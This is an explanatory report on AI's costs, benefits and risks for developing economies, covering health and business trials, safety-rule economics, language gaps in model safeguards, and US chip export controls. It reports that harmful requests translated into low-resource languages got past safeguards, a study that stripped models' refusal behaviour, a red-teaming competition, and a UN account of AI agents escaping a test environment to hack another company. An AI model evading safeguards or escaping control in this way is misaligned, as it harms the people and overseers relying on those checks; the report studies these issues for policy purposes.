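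Few studies measure how AI affects patients' health. Sautmann and Weinert (2026) screened more than 280,000 papers and found nearly 10,000 about AI in health care. Only 57 tested a tool for frontline care with real patients and staff in a low-resource setting, and only 17 of those measured its effect on health, the amount or quality of care, or cost. The World Bank's examples are mixed. In Bangladesh, AI scans raised the number of people screened each day for diabetic eye disease by nearly 40%. In Nigeria, a medical system trained on data from rich countries recommended too many laboratory tests.

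The Kenyan trial of AI business advice fits the optimists' case least well. Small-business owners could ask an assistant on WhatsApp about stock, customers and marketing. Businesses that were already doing well improved, while weaker ones did worse than they would have without the assistant. The less skilled owners tended to follow generic advice even when it did not suit their business, while the stronger ones kept asking until they got usable advice.

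An average across all owners would hide this, because one group's gains offset the other's losses. A ministry looking only at the average might scrap a tool that helps many firms, or roll it out without noticing that it harms the weakest. The pattern may be fairly general, as studies in China have also found that AI raised productivity most in large firms and already productive ones.

AI weather forecasts in the Indian state of Telangana saved some farmers as much as $560, but a typical farmer should expect to save less.

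### Call centres and payments to foreign suppliers

Many middle-class jobs in India, the Philippines and several other countries involve answering calls and processing paperwork for foreign companies. The World Bank warns that companies in rich countries may need fewer workers overseas as AI gets better at this work.

Losses would hurt most where good jobs are already scarce. The Bank names Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, which have set themselves up as regional exporters of services. Youth unemployment in parts of their region exceeds 25%, and many young job seekers are well educated.

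Studies disagree about how AI affects outsourcing. The World Bank reports that on one large freelance platform, jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39% in 2025. But some studies find that AI increases outsourcing by making the workers more productive, and others find no effect. In South Asia, monthly job listings fell by about 20% in the white-collar occupations that AI can most easily replace. Such jobs are few but important to growth. In Kenya, finance, professional services and information technology provided only 2% of jobs but 19% of economic growth between 2006 and 2019.

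Developing economies will keep only part of the economic gain from AI. When a clinic in Nairobi pays a monthly fee for an American model, the fee goes abroad and the clinic keeps whatever the model is worth to it beyond the fee. Fees are low for now, partly because AI companies are selling below cost to win customers. Fees could rise once a ministry has built its records and routines around one supplier and can't easily switch.

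Local firms capture some of the value. The World Bank classified about 3,600 AI start-ups in developing countries and found that 72% adapt existing technology for other businesses, while fewer than 1% work on advancing AI, for example by building the underlying models. Low- and middle-income countries, led by China, Mexico, Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand, also supply about a third of world exports of the goods used to build AI systems. Most low-income countries have little part in that trade, so a larger share of the gain there is likely to go to foreign suppliers.

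### An illustrative calculation for one country

A government that expects these gains has to decide how much of them to risk for the sake of safety. In simple terms, a safety measure pays for a country if:

harm avoided at home + the country's share of the reduction in global risk > cost of the measure + gains delayed

An invented example shows how the comparison works. An economy with an output of $100 billion a year gains $400 million a year from AI. That is 0.4% of output, close to the yearly pace in the IMF's high-adoption scenario.

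Suppose the government makes banks test AI lending systems before they use them. The rule costs $5 million to run and delays a tenth of the year's gain, or $40 million. It prevents $50 million of harm from fraud and wrongful refusals. That exceeds the total cost of $45 million, so the rule benefits the country even if it does nothing for the rest of the world.

The rule's benefit only narrowly exceeds its cost. If the rule delayed an eighth of the gain instead of a tenth, it would cost $55 million, which is more than it is worth. But if the country were gaining only $40 million a year, as under the IMF's present conditions, a tenth of the gain would be $4 million, and the rule's benefit would easily exceed its cost. Optimistic forecasts therefore make safety rules look expensive. Payments to foreign suppliers have the opposite effect, because a country that keeps only three-quarters of the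 $400 million loses $30 million from the delay instead of $40 million.

The cost of delay is uncertain. Some gains only arrive later, but World Bank economists who modelled Poland found that late adoption gave up gains the country could not recover. A good rule might even speed up adoption, because Schindler and colleagues think worries about privacy, bias and misuse can put people off AI where nobody enforces the rules.

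Suppose a catastrophe caused by a frontier AI model would cost a developing country $1 trillion, or ten years' output. If its government spent $20 million on international work to test such models, and this reduced the chance of the catastrophe by one in a million, the expected benefit to the country would be $1 million. On its own, the contribution would be a bad investment.

Suppose that 50 such countries could each contribute. If all of them do, the risk falls by 50 in a million, and each country receives protection worth $50 million for its $20 million contribution. A country that doesn't contribute while the other 49 do still receives protection worth $49 million. The table shows one country's net gain or loss after any contribution.

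| The country's choice | The other 49 stay out | The other 49 contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute | −$19 million | +$30 million |
| Stay out | $0 | +$49 million |

The country is $19 million better off staying out, whatever the others do. If every government reasons this way, nobody contributes, and each country ends up with nothing instead of $30 million. Economists call this the free-rider problem. It arises here even though all 50 governments in the example agree on how large the danger is.

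Several changes would alter the result. An agreement could be written to take effect only if all 50 countries joined, so that each government had to choose between $30 million and nothing. Outside funders could pay part of the cost. A contribution that cost less than $1 million, such as filing reports of AI failures, would pay for itself. The result also depends heavily on the one-in-a-million figure, and nobody knows the true value. A contribution that cut the risk by one in 50,000 would break even even if no other country joined.

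Larger economies also gain more from spending on safety. A $20 trillion economy is 200 times the size of a $100 billion one and might lose 200 times as much in the catastrophe, so the same $20 million would buy it $200 million of protection. The United States and China therefore have reason to pay for frontier safety even if nobody else does.

### Is safety a luxury good?

If AI safety is a luxury good, something on which people spend a larger share of their income as they get richer, then poor countries will care about it once they can afford to. Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist, comes close to this view in the foreword to the Bank's report, where he advises developing countries to let the rich world "agonize over whether AI will one day doom humanity". In the same report, the Bank recommends that governments start with voluntary industry standards and use existing laws against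 present harms, so it is not telling them to ignore safety altogether.

The lending rule counts against the luxury view because it prevents more harm than it costs, which a rule can do at any level of income. The case for such a rule may be stronger where people are poor, since losing $100 to fraud hurts a poor household more than a rich one. By the same reasoning, extra income also matters more to the poor, but the Kenyan business trial suggests that they may not be the ones who receive it.

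A better version of the argument is that governments have limited budgets. The lending rule leaves the country $5 million better off, but a government with only $5 million to spend might do more good by connecting villages to the electricity grid. If so, it should build the grid first, even though the rule is worthwhile. This is a serious reason for a very poor country to delay. It is less convincing when an existing regulator could enforce the rule cheaply, or when the larger cost is delay to private companies, because the government could not have spent that money on the grid.

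The luxury view describes behaviour on frontier safety roughly correctly, but its explanation is probably wrong. In the example, the country stays out because it is small compared with the problem, and the calculation would be the same for a rich country with the same $100 billion economy. Growth would not change this quickly, because if the loss rises in proportion to output, the country's economy would have to grow twentyfold before contributing alone broke even.

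The two explanations lead to different expectations about small rich countries. If safety is a luxury, these countries should pay for safety work on frontier models without much prompting, whereas if they are free riders, they would let the largest economies pay. Singapore and Bahrain signed the September appeal, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, because signing costs almost nothing. Their spending on testing foreign companies' models would be better evidence.

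## Which AI risks fall on developing economies

The $50 million of harm that the lending rule prevented was an invented figure, and nobody has a reliable estimate from a real developing economy. Researchers have instead collected individual cases, and AI's role in them is often smaller or less certain than retellings suggest. There is firmer evidence that the safeguards in AI models work less well in many of the languages people in these countries speak.

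### Elections and surveillance

The evidence that AI contributed to disinformation in Kenya's 2022 election is weak. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) describes altered audio clips and automated accounts, but its only source for them is a BBC article on misinformation about academic qualifications. False stories clearly circulated, but AI may have had little to do with them.

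The case from Ghana is better documented. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned the ChatGPT accounts of a self-described youth organisation, which had used the chatbot to write comments on its own social media posts around the presidential election. The comments were an attempt to influence voters, but they probably reached few people who did not already follow the organisation. Only OpenAI could see the accounts, so Ghana had to rely on a foreign company to find and stop the campaign.

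In *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations*, Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026) point out that AI-written falsehoods can also reach people without internet access, by radio, text message or word of mouth. A platform can label or delete the original post, but not the versions already spreading offline.

Governments can also cause harm. Ugandan police say facial recognition cameras helped them track down and arrest more than 836 suspects, and activists worry about the cameras because of the government's human rights record. A government that watches its opponents with such cameras has little reason to list surveillance as an AI risk, so national strategies probably understate the danger.

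### Cyberattack and fraud

In 2022 criminals attacked more than 20 government agencies in Costa Rica with ransomware, software that locks computers until the victim pays. The government declared a national emergency. *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* (Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan, 2025) puts the cost at about 2.4% of the country's annual output. As a share of output, that is six times what AI would add in Sub-Saharan Africa in a typical year of the IMF's high-adoption scenario.

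The attack came before ChatGPT, so it is evidence of the damage that weak defences allow, not of AI's effects. Wiaterek and colleagues expect AI to make such attacks more frequent and more severe. This is likely, because an attacker with a capable model needs less skill. AI also helps defenders find flaws in their software, but someone still has to install the fixes, and a ministry with two technicians will take longer to do that than a large bank. Households are similarly exposed to fraud, because they are less likely to recover savings lost to a scam where no bank or regulator compensates victims.

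According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), AI agents left their test environment in the summer of 2026 and broke into another company's systems, and the UN's scientific panel on AI warned that such a local failure could spread across national borders. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said yes when asked in November whether a frontier AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). A court in Barbados could order such a payment but would struggle to collect it from a company with no assets on the island.

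### Job loss without unemployment pay

Many developing economies grew by offering cheap labour to foreign companies. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* that AI could remove this advantage. They expect these countries to lose office work first, then factory work as AI makes robots more useful.

The recent fall in outsourced freelance jobs fits the first part of this account, though the wider evidence on outsourcing is mixed. The second part is still a forecast.

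Losing a job also causes more hardship where there is no social insurance. An office worker in a rich country can usually draw unemployment benefits. Few low-income countries pay them, so a dismissed worker has to rely on savings and relatives, some of whom may have depended on the lost salary. Poor countries have fewer jobs that AI can automate, so they may well lose a smaller share of their jobs to AI but suffer more hardship per job lost.

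### Dependence on foreign suppliers

Segun and colleagues report that Huawei plans to invest $430 million in African data centres and that Alibaba offers cloud services in South Africa. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million programme to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary care clinics in Rwanda and other African countries. These projects are signs of dependence on foreign suppliers, not of harm, and the clinics may well treat patients better with the tools. The harm would come later, if the supplier raised its prices or withdrew the tools.

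In July 2026, the UN's panel warned that poorer nations could be unable to build, inspect or audit the systems they increasingly depend on (The Next Web, 2026). To address this, Mottley wants a "kill switch" to be a condition of sale, so that a government could cut off a foreign model in an emergency.

The supplier or its government could also cut off a small country's access to the model. A kill switch would not help with that, and the country's own government would hesitate to use one if its hospitals could not run without the model. Paper records or a second supplier would help whether the supplier cut off access or the country shut the model down, but the country would have to pay for them every year, even when nothing goes wrong.

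### What safety tests built elsewhere can miss

A developer that tests a model before release decides which harms to look for, which settings to test in, and how much damage counts as serious. Ireri and colleagues argue that developers mostly make these decisions with rich countries in mind, so a model can pass its tests and still be dangerous in an African hospital.

A model's safety often depends on the people and equipment around it. Suppose a developer tests an AI medical assistant on the assumption that a clinician will check its advice. Sub-Saharan Africa has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, against the 4.45 that the World Health Organization considers necessary for universal health coverage, and only 40% of the region's health facilities have reliable electricity. In many clinics nobody will have time to check the advice, so mistakes the developer expected a clinician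 to catch will reach patients.

Ireri and colleagues compare this with the World Health Organization's malaria campaign of 1955 to 1966, which used much the same eradication method everywhere. The campaign eliminated malaria in many regions but failed in Africa, where the money went to eradication while public health systems were too weak to deal with existing cases.

The definition of serious damage has a similar problem. OpenAI and Anthropic focus on harms that would kill thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Ireri and colleagues keep the threshold of thousands of deaths or grave injuries but replace the dollar figure with 5% of a country's annual output. The table applies their measure to the three economies they discuss.

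| Country | Annual output | 5% of output | A $200 billion loss, compared with output |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | $3.6 trillion | $180 billion | 6% |
| Kenya | $130 billion | $6.5 billion | 154% |
| São Tomé and Príncipe | $822 million | $41 million | 243 times |

The two measures nearly agree for the United Kingdom, but a loss in Kenya would have to be 30 times Ireri and colleagues' threshold to reach $200 billion. The criticism applies less to California and New York, because their frontier AI laws set thresholds of $1 billion, well below 5% of Kenya's output. The proposal could also count a single large bank fraud as a catastrophe in a very small economy such as São Tomé and Príncipe, which a developer with customers in 190 countries is unlikely to accept.

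Ireri and colleagues also require that the harm would not have happened without frontier AI and that it comes suddenly, over weeks or months. None of the cases described so far would qualify. Costa Rica's attackers did not use frontier AI, the Ghanaian campaign did no known damage on that scale, and jobs disappear too slowly. Ireri and colleagues deliberately leave slow harms to other methods. The case for testing severe risks in Africa therefore rests on plausible scenarios, and they propose a method but report no test results of their own.

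They suggest making the scenarios less speculative by splitting the work between two groups of experts. AI specialists would estimate what future models will be able to do. Local health officials, biosecurity specialists and conflict analysts would then estimate what would happen if someone used those abilities in their country.

They also concluded that Africa does not face its own kind of misalignment (a model pursuing goals its makers did not intend). Developers everywhere train models with the same mathematics and similar designs, so a model can learn to exploit a flaw in its training in any country. Testing in Africa would serve developers' own interests, because unfamiliar languages and conditions may expose the problem sooner. An African government with a small budget has reason to spend it on local harms and leave the general problem to the companies that create it.

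The hardest practical objection to all of this is that money is scarce. In early 2026, refurbished equipment to run a very large open model cost $40,000 to $300,000 or more, while a machine that could run a mid-sized one cost $4,500 to $9,000. Many universities could afford the smaller machine, and researchers can cut costs by using a cheap model for most work and an expensive one for the hard cases.

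Finding people may be harder. A contributor to *The AI safety conversation is missing 1.4 billion people*, an online discussion, thought the people doing AI safety work in Africa "can be counted on two hands". That is probably too low, since Segun and colleagues' paper alone has 25 authors, most of them at African institutions. The contributor's other claim, that most of these people do the work alongside other jobs and without dedicated funding, is more believable.

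### Weaker safeguards in local languages

Researchers found in 2023 that people could often get past a model's safeguards by translating a harmful request into a language with little digital text, as *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) recounts. Newer measurements show that the best models' safeguards now work almost as well in these languages as in others, but those of many cheaper models do not.

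Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *AfriGuard*, tested models in ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Yorùbá. They had an AI model write scenarios set in the countries concerned, with harmless and harmful requests for each one. Native speakers checked the scenarios, labelled the requests and corrected the translations. Another AI model then scored the answers from 0 to 100 on how well they handled the risk and on the quality of the language. Some of the results were:

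| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 9B | 55.1 | 77.4 | 46.3 | 73.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

The first two models are closed and the other three are open. Researchers adapted AfriqueQwen for African languages. The judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, from the same company as the top-scoring model, so it may have favoured that model's style. That bias could not easily explain why Llama scores 44 points lower in African languages than in English.

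Weak language skills can also make a model look safer than it is. Azime and colleagues often found models replying to harmful requests with garbled or incomplete text. A simple test would count that as a refusal, although the model had not identified the request as harmful. If a developer improved the model's Hausa without any safety training in Hausa, it might give useful answers to the same requests.

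*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) suggests why safeguards fail. The study examined the pattern of activity inside models that is associated with refusal in English. When the same kind of harmful request came in Twi, Hausa, Amharic or Swahili, less than 10% of that signal remained in most combinations of model and language. The models seemed to represent the meaning of the request without connecting it to refusal.

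Safety training can also make answers less useful, and this tends to affect English speakers least. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) took four open models and made a copy of each with its tendency to refuse removed. They asked both versions harmless questions that sound dangerous, and an AI judge picked the more helpful answer. They measured the loss of usefulness in each language as the share of questions on which the judge preferred the modified copy.

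Yoon and colleagues compared English with Arabic, Chinese, Korean, Thai and Vietnamese. In most of the non-English languages, safety training reduced the usefulness of answers more than it did in English, and in many cases it also gave weaker protection. Much of the lost usefulness came from answers that left out practical detail, so counting refusals would have missed it. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the study covered no African language. Still, the findings give governments in countries such as Vietnam and Thailand fair grounds to complain about how companies do safety training, apart from any suspicion about motives.

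In November 2026, a brief on capacity-building from the UN's scientific panel similarly found that AI models still perform "far worse" and can be less safe in many languages, from African languages to Caribbean creoles, allAfrica reported. Users can bypass the models' protections more easily in some languages with little digital text, according to the *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary from the UN's innovation network (UNIN). The panel advises governments to test models in local languages and dialects before using them in public services (Boechat, 2026, *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems*).

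According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the panel also advises countries to consider narrower systems or adapted open models, and says they can "sidestep many AI risks" while preparing to share in the benefits. This advice is sensible for a tool that does one thing, such as identifying crop diseases from photographs. It is less reassuring for a general chatbot, because the open models in Azime and colleagues' study had much larger language gaps than the closed ones. Choosing a modest model also does not protect a country from criminals abroad who use a powerful one.

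A government can benefit from these measurements even if it has no influence over developers. A health ministry that chose GPT-5.6 Luna over Llama 3.1 would get a model that scores 64 points higher on safety in African languages. But it would give up some independence, because GPT-5.6 Luna is a closed American service, while the ministry could run Llama 3.1 itself.

Extra training may soften this trade-off. Azime and colleagues used their data to train a small filter for harmful requests that was competitive with filters up to 30 times larger. Producing test data locally is also feasible. According to the *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark* from GSMA, the mobile industry association, 320 participants in a 2026 competition that GSMA supported submitted more than 42,000 attempts to make models misbehave. The organisers kept 4,216 verified tests.

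According to Tech Policy Press' *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Should Tackle the AI Language Gap*, the market has failed to provide the investment needed to close that gap. Speakers of the languages AI handles badly are often poor, so companies have less to gain from serving them well.

### Why countries without frontier AI might care about it

Abungu and colleagues expected that within five to ten years, AI could do economically valuable work at or above human level. Progress since 2024 has made that prediction much easier to accept. They argue that such AI will reach every country, whether or not its government is ready, because businesses and states everywhere will want the efficiency. Myanmar went from less than 1% of its people online in 2011 to about 44% in 2020 through technology built elsewhere, and people used the new platforms to spread hate speech and worsen ethnic violence.

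AI could worsen existing weaknesses in developing economies. Those that depend on cheap labour could lose export income. Wars could become deadlier in countries with frequent armed conflict, and rulers in countries with weak institutions could use AI to stay in power. People with high trust in technology would be easier to manipulate, and local cultures could lose ground to the ones that dominate the training data. Developers could also fail to make the most advanced systems follow human values, which could cause enormous loss of life or even human extinction.

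Nobody can put a reliable probability on that last danger. In its brief on the summer 2026 incident, the UN's panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable. The other five dangers could all happen even if AI does exactly what its owner wants, so a finance minister who thinks extinction is far-fetched still has reason to worry about export income.

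Abungu and colleagues conclude that people who care about these countries should try to influence how companies develop highly capable AI. This is the weaker part of the argument, because those people would need a way to influence the companies. Kenya is the only developing economy listed as a participant in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), in which government bodies jointly tested two open models. Kenyan staff judged the answers in Kiswahili and wrote that part of the report, and they found differences of up to 31 percentage points between the models. But Singapore led the exercise and ran the models on its own platform, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found no record that Kenya had direct access to them.

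Kenya's contribution was useful but gave it little power over what the companies did next. Rich countries have some of the same trouble. The UN's panel found that most countries, "including many advanced economies", lack the expertise to assess frontier models, according to the Irish Examiner's *Rapid spread of AI may worsen global inequality, UN warns*. A small country acting alone also faces the free-rider problem, so the practical lesson from Abungu and colleagues is probably to prepare for these harms at home and look for allies on the rest.

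### An African agenda for AI safety

Segun and colleagues found that only 26.8% of the African states they had data for showed concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. When they wrote in 2025, no African country had a dedicated AI safety institute. They propose five measures: policies that protect the human rights of the people most exposed to harm, an African AI safety institute, public education about AI, an early warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages, and a yearly African Union forum on AI safety and security.

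Their definition of safety is broad and includes social, economic and environmental harm. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026), Liz Orembo, who sits on the technical committee for Kenya's AI policy, objects that calls for common testing assume countries already agree on what safety is. A broad definition covers harms that a frontier developer would ignore, but it makes priorities harder to set. An institute with a small staff could easily struggle to cover deepfakes, job losses and the water use of data centres all at once.

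Segun and colleagues' five measures also differ greatly in cost and how soon they would help. The language tests look like the best place to start, because volunteers can produce them, as the 2026 competition showed, and any ministry buying an AI system can use the results. Specialists for a continental institute would be scarce and expensive, and a yearly forum would achieve little without findings to discuss.

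These proposals have less independent support than they appear to, because the papers share authors. Cecil Abungu co-wrote all three of the Abungu, Ireri and Segun papers, and two of the three people who wrote the Brookings argument below also worked on the Segun paper. The papers agree partly because they come from a small research community whose members share ideas. The language measurements are stronger evidence because other groups have found similar gaps with different methods.

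### Whether safety work helps innovation

Wiaterek and colleagues, writing for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, argue that developing countries can pursue both safety and innovation. They reason that people adopt technology they trust and investors prefer countries with predictable rules, so safety work should bring economic gains sooner. Technology that suits local conditions is also less likely to fail. If they are right, even a government that cares only about growth should fund some safety work.

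They offer two main examples. They say Kenya's mobile payment service M-PESA spread widely because its security and institutional backing reassured users. The Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines cost more than $2 billion and never operated, which they blame on neglect of local risks.

Both examples can support the opposite conclusion. Kenya's central bank let M-PESA start in 2007 without detailed rules for mobile money and wrote them years later, when millions of people were already using the service. The Philippine government left its finished plant idle partly because of safety fears, so a sceptic could count the $2 billion as a cost of caution. Wiaterek and colleagues also say that public trust in AI is already high in these countries, so more trust probably wouldn't speed up adoption much. A lack of electricity and skills seems to be a larger obstacle.

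The argument is more convincing for some kinds of safety work than for others. Protecting government computers in Costa Rica would have paid for itself if it had prevented even part of the damage. The Nigerian system that ordered too many laboratory tests showed that testing a medical system on local patients is hard to separate from making it work. The argument is less convincing for work on frontier models, because a government that helps test them for biological weapons risks does not improve the software its clinics use.

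M-PESA's history suggests an inexpensive way to regulate AI. A regulator can let a service start small, watch what goes wrong and write the rules as it grows. This can work for lending software or a farming chatbot, because their faults show up while few people depend on them, but it would fail for a model that can do catastrophic damage the first time someone misuses it.

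## Why safety rules are suspected of restricting access

If the first misuse of a model could cause catastrophic damage, someone would have to decide before its release whether it was safe and who could have it. In September 2026, ministers from two developing countries told the UN Security Council that a few governments and companies should not make such decisions alone.

Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, said of calls to slow frontier AI that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping", as Jahangir and Hendrix report. Gatekeeping is when a few states or companies use safety rules or supply restrictions to decide who may have a technology. Dar still wanted humans to limit the speed and nature of AI's future capabilities, according to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026). Such limits arguably go further than the mandatory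 testing in the September appeal. But he feared that a few countries would set the pace while restrictions held the rest back, and that a safety agenda would be used to exclude them.

The Democratic Republic of the Congo's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, made a different objection at the same session. According to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), she said developing countries could not be "mere users" of technology from elsewhere, and should not simply receive standards they had too little part in making. More chips and models might satisfy Pakistan, but they would not give Congo a larger part in making those standards.

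The reasoning behind both statements is roughly that a few states and companies hold the frontier models, chips and cloud services, and that limits on developing or distributing AI preserve this concentration. Countries that start late would therefore remain customers, permanently dependent on those suppliers, while everyone shares the safety benefits.

A limit can freeze the present distribution of AI or change it, depending on whom it binds. If a pause stopped only the leading companies, those behind could keep working and the gap would shrink, whereas a limit on chip sales would widen it. The argument that limits freeze the distribution also holds only if latecomers would otherwise catch up, which is doubtful for a country without reliable electricity. It is therefore strongest for countries such as India, Brazil and Malaysia, which have the money and engineers to build more of their own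 AI.

### Where the computing power is

The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that about 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The other 18% is spread across the rest of the world, which includes Europe, Japan and the Gulf states as well as every developing economy except China.

Ownership is similarly concentrated. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The data miss some owners, so the exact share is uncertain. Some of this equipment is outside the United States, but a country that hosts it does not necessarily control it.

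A buyer who cannot get American chips has few alternatives. Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of global AI compute, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main Chinese supplier, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

Safety rules did not create most of this concentration. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, when the United States was not enforcing any worldwide limit on chip sales. American companies were buying far more chips than anyone else. Export controls do help explain China's position. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the computing power, partly because it relies on weaker chips.

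### American controls on chips

In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that sorted countries into three tiers of access to advanced chips. The United States and 18 allies, all of them rich, could buy the chips almost freely, while countries under an American arms embargo, such as China and Russia, could buy practically none. The middle tier included India, Brazil, Kenya and most other developing economies. The rule limited each country in that tier to roughly 50,000 chips up to 2027, with exceptions for approved companies. The tiers did not strictly follow national wealth, since Singapore, Switzerland and Israel were also in the middle one.

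This rule came closer than any other to what Dar described, because it tied access to safety. Countries that wanted more chips had to accept conditions they had not helped to write. The rule's stated aim was to supply the most advanced models and large clusters of chips to buyers and countries "willing to abide by certain safety and security mitigations", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

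Exporters were due to start complying in May 2025. That month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). The tiers did not directly deprive any country of chips, although some investors may have delayed data centres while the rule was pending. Older controls on China continued. In May 2026 the US government confirmed that companies based in China or other embargoed countries needed a licence even for subsidiaries elsewhere, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

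The replacement took effect on 19 November 2026. The Commerce Department formally cancelled the tiers and introduced two new licence requirements in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

One rule covers data centres anywhere in the world that rent a significant amount of compute to companies from embargoed countries, chiefly China. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 model, which is a small fraction of what a large data centre holds. A Malaysian operator that rents more than this to Chinese customers has 90 days to obtain a licence or may face restrictions on future chip purchases.

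The other requirement applies to advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned and the exporter reports the sale. All but Singapore are developing economies. The bureau's reason is that chips sold to these countries are more likely than normal to end up elsewhere.

The new rule also restores older licence requirements for three groups of countries, which have long included Egypt, Kazakhstan, Pakistan and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The two of these governments that complained in the Security Council therefore appear to need American permission for advanced chips.

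A licence requirement still allows approved exports, and there is substantial evidence of smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had taken between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total AI compute. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Trading partners' figures often differ for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, but this gap is very large.

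The case for restricting Brazil is much less clear. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) notes that the rule never explains why Brazil is on the list, and suggests that the reason may be TikTok's planned data centre at the port of Pecém. Commercial recommendation systems, the kind that choose videos for TikTok's users, are exempt from the restriction on remote access but not from the country-wide licence requirement. So if TikTok was the concern, every Brazilian university and bank now needs a licence because of one company.

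There is a reasonable security argument for exempting American-owned buyers, since American prosecutors can pursue an American company more easily than a Thai one. But the exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors. A hospital in São Paulo can still rent the chips from an American company's data centre in the city, while a Brazilian company that wanted to own them would have to apply to Washington. Brazil could therefore have less control over its compute, even if the amount stayed the same.

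Governments have also had reason to doubt that security is the only motive. In January 2026, the United States made certain chips easier to sell to China itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. The November rule came out as President Trump left to meet China's president, Xi Jinping. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026) notes that Trump often threatens China over technology before such meetings, and that the Commerce Department was under pressure over smuggling. Malaysia and Brazil may partly be caught in a negotiation between the United States and China.

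Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status in the export control system. A government with few customs inspectors could therefore be punished for smuggling it lacks the means to stop.

Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, argue that export controls and technological blockades make countries less able and less willing to cooperate on AI safety. They wrote for the China-based World Internet Conference, and many of the contributors work for Chinese institutions with an obvious interest in cheaper chips. They give no example of a government that left a safety agreement because of export controls. Singapore and Brazil are worth watching because both have supported international AI rules and now need licences.

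### American exports and restricted models

The United States also wants to sell AI abroad. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote complete packages of American AI, from chips and data storage to models and applications. In its press release for the November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the government again committed itself to the "global adoption of American technology". ("Super intelligence" is now its official name for AI.)

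This policy counts against the idea that Washington wants to keep developing countries away from AI. It seems to want them as customers, and to keep Chinese companies out. Developing countries therefore have less reason to fear exclusion but more reason to fear dependence. A ministry that buys its chips, models and software as one package avoids a lot of technical work, but will find it harder to replace any single part later.

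Companies restrict access too. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. The purpose was to let defenders repair widely used software before attackers had similar tools. The partners Anthropic named were mostly large American companies.

A government in Central America or West Africa that isn't a partner in such an arrangement still benefits somewhat, because it uses the same operating systems and browsers and receives the same fixes. But the partners are unlikely to check the tax software that a local contractor wrote for it. When a comparable model reaches criminals, the tax office won't have had the months of preparation that the partners had. Developers could reduce this disadvantage by giving national cybersecurity teams in poorer countries supervised access during those months.

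### Open-weight models

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. When a developer publishes them, anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and adapt it, and no supplier or government can take the copy back. The best open-weight models are now mostly Chinese, from companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. They are some months behind the best closed models, but that hardly matters for translation or advice about crops.

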